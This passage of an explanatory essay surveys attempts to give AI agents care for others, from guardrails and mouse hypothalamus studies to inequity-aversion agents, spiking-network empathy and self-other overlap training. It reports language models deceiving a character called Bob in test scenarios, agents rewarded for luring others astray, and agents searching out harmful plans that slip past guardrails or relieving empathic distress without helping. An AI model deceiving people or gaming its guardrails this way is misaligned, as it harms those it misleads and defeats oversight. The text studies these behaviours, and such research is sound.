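A robot can check the rule about its arm with a camera and a distance measurement. Empathy is much harder to check, because the agent must estimate how a plan would affect people's feelings, and the guardrail is only as good as that estimate. Suppose the estimate has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the harm in each harmful plan. An agent that considers 10 harmful plans has about a 1% chance of finding one that passes the guardrail, but an agent that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find one. If that plan also has the lowest task cost, the agent will choose it.

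Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun expects guardrails to make AI safe by construction, much as careful engineering and regulation make aeroplanes safe. But an agent searching for the permitted plan that best meets its objective will tend to find gaps in its guardrails, whereas the weather doesn't search for the weakest part of a wing.

The subservience and empathy guardrails can also conflict. When the doctoral student tells her assistant to stop mentioning the time, subservience requires it to comply, but empathy may require one more reminder. If both guardrails are absolute, the assistant may have no permitted plan, so designers would have to decide which takes priority. Hinton thinks subservience can't last, while LeCun makes it one of his main protections.

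### The cells that make a mouse care

Parental care depends on the medial preoptic area, a region at the front of the hypothalamus. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found that certain neurons there that produce a small protein called galanin become active when mice look after pups. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, a 2024 review, reports that in the team's experiments, destroying these neurons severely impaired care in both sexes, and stimulating them with light suppressed attacks on pups by males that had never mated.

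According to *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour*, virgin female mice without galanin neurons attacked pups, but males and females that had already mated did not. Stimulating the neurons made mice groom pups and carry them back to the nest, but did not affect other parental behaviour.

Later studies have found some of the signals that control these neurons. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* reports that the hormone prolactin excited 11 of 13 galanin neurons recorded in virgin males. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (2025) reports that virgin females became more parental when another group of hypothalamic neurons was switched on. In mothers with no pups present, switching on the same group raised the share of active galanin neurons from 7.7% to 48.1%.

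The experiments don't show how much of this behaviour is motivated. Stimulation might make a mouse want the pup to be safe, or it might only block attacks and trigger grooming movements. A motive would also affect what the mouse does in new situations, for example by leading it to learn an unfamiliar task to reach a pup. *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* describes connections from the preoptic area to the brain's reward regions and to regions that control the movements. Researchers think the connections to the reward regions carry the motivation to care, so the galanin neurons may be involved in both motivation and movement.

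### How far the comparison goes

The mouse experiments support part of Hinton's proposal. A virgin male that attacks pups and a father that looks after them are about equally intelligent, so care doesn't come automatically with intelligence. A small group of cells can change how an animal treats something helpless. This fits Byrnes's view that a brain's innate drives are separate from its ability to learn and plan.

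But the same cells also show how conditional care can be. *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* explains that virgin male mice often attack pups, but retrieve them after mating and living with a female. In *Gestational immune activation disrupts hypothalamic neurocircuits of maternal care behavior*, researchers activated mothers' immune systems during pregnancy, and the mothers' galanin neurons were later less active when they retrieved pups. An agent's care could similarly depend on an unnoticed condition that always held in training.

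Parents are also partial to their own children. If the laboratory's agent treated the manager as its child, it might take the other groups' machines for her, much as an agent that empowers only one person would. Designers also can't assume that parental care will spread to everyone. LeCun points out that people often protect helpless or cute animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. That is encouraging, but such care can be weak, since people do eat many of those animals.

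The weaker party has less control than Hinton's comparison suggests. A baby can get food and comfort by crying, but it can't make its mother sign a contract or take it off a doctor's waiting list. As children get older, parents often override what they want, for instance by locking the medicine cabinet or sending them to bed. An agent that treated the doctoral student this way might lock her account until morning. In Toronto, Hinton presented a slide saying that such an AI would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", which makes the AI the judge of that potential. Parents usually step back as their children become capable, but an agent that remained far more capable than any adult might never see a reason to do so.

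Mice recognise pups partly by chemical signals and high-pitched calls, but signals can be copied. A cuckoo chick, for example, gets a smaller bird to feed it by imitating signals of need. An agent that responded to such signals would have to distinguish real need from imitation. It might also find that it could produce the signs of contentment in those it cares for without making them content.

### Guilt and envy among apple-pickers

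The earliest of three attempts to build concern for others borrowed from economics instead of the brain. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave game-playing agents a dislike of unequal results. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. With N players and rewards r, player i gets

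Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other players. The α term penalises a player for having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the β term penalises a player for having more, which they compare to guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if one of five players has 6 apples and the others have 2 each, the richest player's utility is 6 − (0.05/4) × 16 = 5.8, and each of the others gets 2 − (5/4) × 4 = −3.

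The penalty for guilt is small at each step, but it accumulates over the game. Players earn apples at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade with time, and they applied the penalty at every step. If the totals fade by 3% a step, a player who eats one apple while nobody else eats any receives a total penalty of 0.05 × (1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + …), or about 1.7, which is more than the apple's reward of 1.

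The researchers tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Players in both games can also fine one another, which takes 1 point from the player who imposes the fine and 50 from the target. Agents trained only to collect apples did badly in both games.

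Guilt worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents in a group had a sense of guilt, two of them regularly cleaned the water and the group collected far more apples. Envy worked better in Harvest, where a single envious agent could protect the orchard by fining the others for picking too much, but the fines used up much of what the group gained. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and the method worked only when most of the group had the same sense of guilt.

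The envious agents weren't acting out of concern for others. Under the formula, an envious agent would rather everyone had nothing (a utility of 0) than have 2 apples while someone else has 6. In another test, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained none themselves. Guilt is closer to concern, since guilty agents gave away some of their own apples. But a guilty agent with more apples than the others could also ease its guilt by throwing some away, which wouldn't help anyone.

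Hughes and colleagues didn't test whether cooperation lasted once the penalties were removed after training. When they delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared, so the agents seem to have relied on receiving them promptly. Further training with rewards only for apples would probably erode the cooperation, because agents trained that way from the start never learned to cooperate.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes generous agents designed to be harder to exploit. They give gifts to other agents, depending on the relationships they have learned. This makes sense among equals, but it would be risky to make an agent's kindness to people depend on what they could do for it.

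### Catching someone else's distress

In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built a small spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons send pulses as real ones do. An agent first explores a grid with dangers in it. When it is in distress, its colour turns from green to red, and the network strengthens the connection between the neurons that respond to red and its "distress" neurons. When the agent later sees another agent turn red, its own distress neurons fire.

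These neurons suppress simulated dopamine neurons. If S is the dopamine neurons' firing rate and P is the rate the agent expects, then

δ = S − P, and P rises by 0.2 × δ after each step

total reward = reward for the agent's own task + 30 × δ

In the main test, the agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for reaching its own goal. While it is on its way, another agent becomes distressed, and the first agent can rescue it by going to a different square. The researchers set the first agent's empathy level by adding connections that quieten the distress neurons. After training, an agent with empathy set at 95% made the rescue in every episode. At 70% it did so in five to nine of every ten episodes, and at 10% it never did.

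Helping took the agent only a few steps in this test, and it could still reach its own goal afterwards and collect the 10 points. The team also tried a game with three agents and ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points but takes 4 from the one that clears it, so each agent does best if another does the work.

| Agents | Snowdrifts cleared, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 4.3 |
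| Reinforcement learning that imagines being in the other's place | 4.6 |
| Inequity aversion | 6.2 |
| Agents that share their rewards | 6.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues' agents, full empathy | 8.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues' agents, no empathy | 0.3 |

Empathy made a large difference within the team's own design. Comparing different designs is harder, because without empathy the spiking network cleared far fewer drifts than an ordinary selfish learner. The network may be worse at finding the 2 points an agent earns by clearing a drift itself.

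The agent's empathic reward comes from relief of its own distress. In the rescue test, the other agent turns green only when it is rescued. Painting it green or turning away would also stop the first agent's distress neurons from firing. The experiments didn't offer those options, but the agents did clear fewer drifts, 6.8 instead of 8.5, when they could see only a 3 × 3 area around themselves.

The formula also gives the agent little reason to prevent distress. Suppose that S and P are both 0.5 when all is well, and that S drops to 0 for one step while the other agent is in distress. The agent loses 30 × 0.5 = 15 points, and P falls to 0.4. When S recovers, the agent gains 3 points, then 2.4, then 1.92, and so on, which add up to 15. These gains cancel the loss, so the agent would prefer no accident to an accident followed by a rescue only because it discounts later rewards.

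Other agents can exploit this kind of empathy. Zhao and colleagues added an agent that faked distress half the time when it was safe. Over ten trials, the empathic agent made 124 genuine rescues and 63 unnecessary ones, and it reached its own goal only four times. The researchers then had the empathic agent check whether it would have been distressed in the other agent's surroundings. With this check, it was no longer deceived and reached its goal in every trial. They acknowledge that this deception was crude and that a subtler one would be harder to detect.

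### Making "Bob" look like "you"

Marc Carauleanu and his colleagues at AE Studio, a software company, tried to reduce deception in language models by changing how the models represent other people. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, gave a model pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. Training then reduces

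loss = average of (A_self − A_other)²

Here A_self and A_other are the activations of the same neurons in one layer of the network for the two sentences. If two neurons have activations of 0.2 and 0.8 for the first sentence and 0.6 and 0.4 for the second, the loss is (0.16 + 0.16)/2 = 0.16. The idea is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it represents Bob the way it represents itself, it shouldn't mislead him either.

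In the test, the model and Bob are both trying to get an expensive object, only the model has its location, and Bob asks which room to try. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counted as deception.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | With a request to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
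| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models' scores on a general ability test changed little. They could also still tell where Bob would think an object was when he had seen it somewhere else, although the largest model's accuracy fell from 100% to 95%. In a new treasure-hunt scenario, the two larger models stopped deceiving altogether, while Mistral still deceived in almost every case.

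The results for Mistral are less reliable than those for the larger models. With only two rooms to choose from, a model that answered at random would be deceptive half the time. Before the training, changing Bob's name and rewording the question and the goals alone cut Mistral's deception rate from 73.6% to 40.4%. An earlier abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gave different figures for the same model, 95.2% before training and 15.9% after.

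It is also hard to call the trained models caring, because the answer that counts as honest helps a burglar to steal. The models might have learned to care about Bob, to tell the truth, or just to name the room with the valuable object when somebody asks for a recommendation. Tests for which these explanations predict different answers would help to distinguish them, for example one in which a true answer would put somebody in danger.

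The request for honesty was a single sentence, so it was a weak baseline. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared methods on a wide range of models that lie. They got the best results from training on general examples that discourage deception and from prompts that encourage honesty.

Carauleanu and colleagues also tested two simple agents that move around a two-dimensional space. The blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and the red agent follows it. Blue gets extra reward for luring red to the wrong landmark. After overlap training, blue went almost straight to the goal, even though it was still rewarded for deceiving red. An agent that gets no extra reward for deception behaves the same way.

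Blue may have become honest by ignoring red, which would make this result weaker evidence that overlap can resist a bad reward. The researchers trained blue to have similar activations whether red was out of sight or nearby. An agent that reacts the same way whether or not anyone is there can't lure anyone into a trap or help anyone. The overlap loss also stayed on while blue was earning its deceptive reward, so the experiment doesn't show what blue would do once the loss was removed.

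### Why empathy based on resemblance fades

In a reply to Millidge, Byrnes argues that empathy based on resemblance should fade as a learner learns to distinguish its own injuries from other people's, unless some other reward supports it.

A very simple learner shows how this happens. Suppose it predicts how bad an injury will be by adding up a number for "someone is hurt" and a number for whose injury it is. Its own injuries have a value of −1, and other people's have no effect on it, so their value is 0. It starts with every number at 0 and adjusts them a little after each error:

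| | "Someone is hurt" | "It is me" | "It is someone else" | Own injury | Another's injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After only its own injuries | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| After many injuries of both kinds | −1/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 | −1 | 0 |

At first, the learner rates another's injury as half as bad as its own, even though nobody built in empathy. Eventually it rates another's injury as neutral, although its reactions to the two still overlap. If the two cases were more alike, the empathy would last longer, but it would still vanish eventually as long as the learner could tell them apart.

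Overlap training works against this by making the cases harder to tell apart. If it succeeded completely, the learner would give both injuries the same value. With equal numbers of each, its best choice would be −1/2, which is wrong by half a point every time. Ordinary training would then reward any change that restored the distinction. Carauleanu and colleagues recognise that useful tasks depend on telling oneself from others, and suggest adding a loss term that protects the model's abilities. The better that term works, the more of the distinction the model keeps, and it could use that distinction to deceive.

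Zhao and colleagues' agents avoid the problem because the link between seeing red and feeling distress grows stronger during an agent's own experiences and doesn't change during the decision-making stage. The link therefore doesn't weaken when the agent sees another in danger but isn't harmed itself. An agent that kept correcting all its predictions might lose the link, so designers who wanted this kind of empathy would have to protect it from later learning.

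Byrnes's argument applies less directly to language models. They have no body to hurt, and they learn about people from text, in which writers describe other people's pain as bad, as well as their own. A model would lose the overlap between how it represents itself and others only if later training rewarded it for treating the two differently. Developers are likely to train agents this way, because an agent that negotiates for a client has to hide the client's lowest acceptable price from the other side.

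Carauleanu and colleagues support overlap by citing brain scans in which unusually altruistic people responded more similarly than usual to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits responded less similarly. But similar responses could be a result of caring about others, not the cause of it. Little, Solomonova and colleagues also note in *The discrimination of self from other as a component of empathy* that many definitions of empathy require a person to know that the feeling belongs to someone else.

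*Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) contrasts the Golden Rule, which asks people to imagine themselves in another's place, with the advice of the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who urged them to extend the concern they already feel for those close to them. Overlap training resembles the first, and Hinton's proposal is closer to the second. Extending concern doesn't require an agent to blur the difference between itself and others, so the concern wouldn't weaken as the agent learned to tell them apart. But the agent needs some real concern to begin with, and nobody has yet shown how to give it that.
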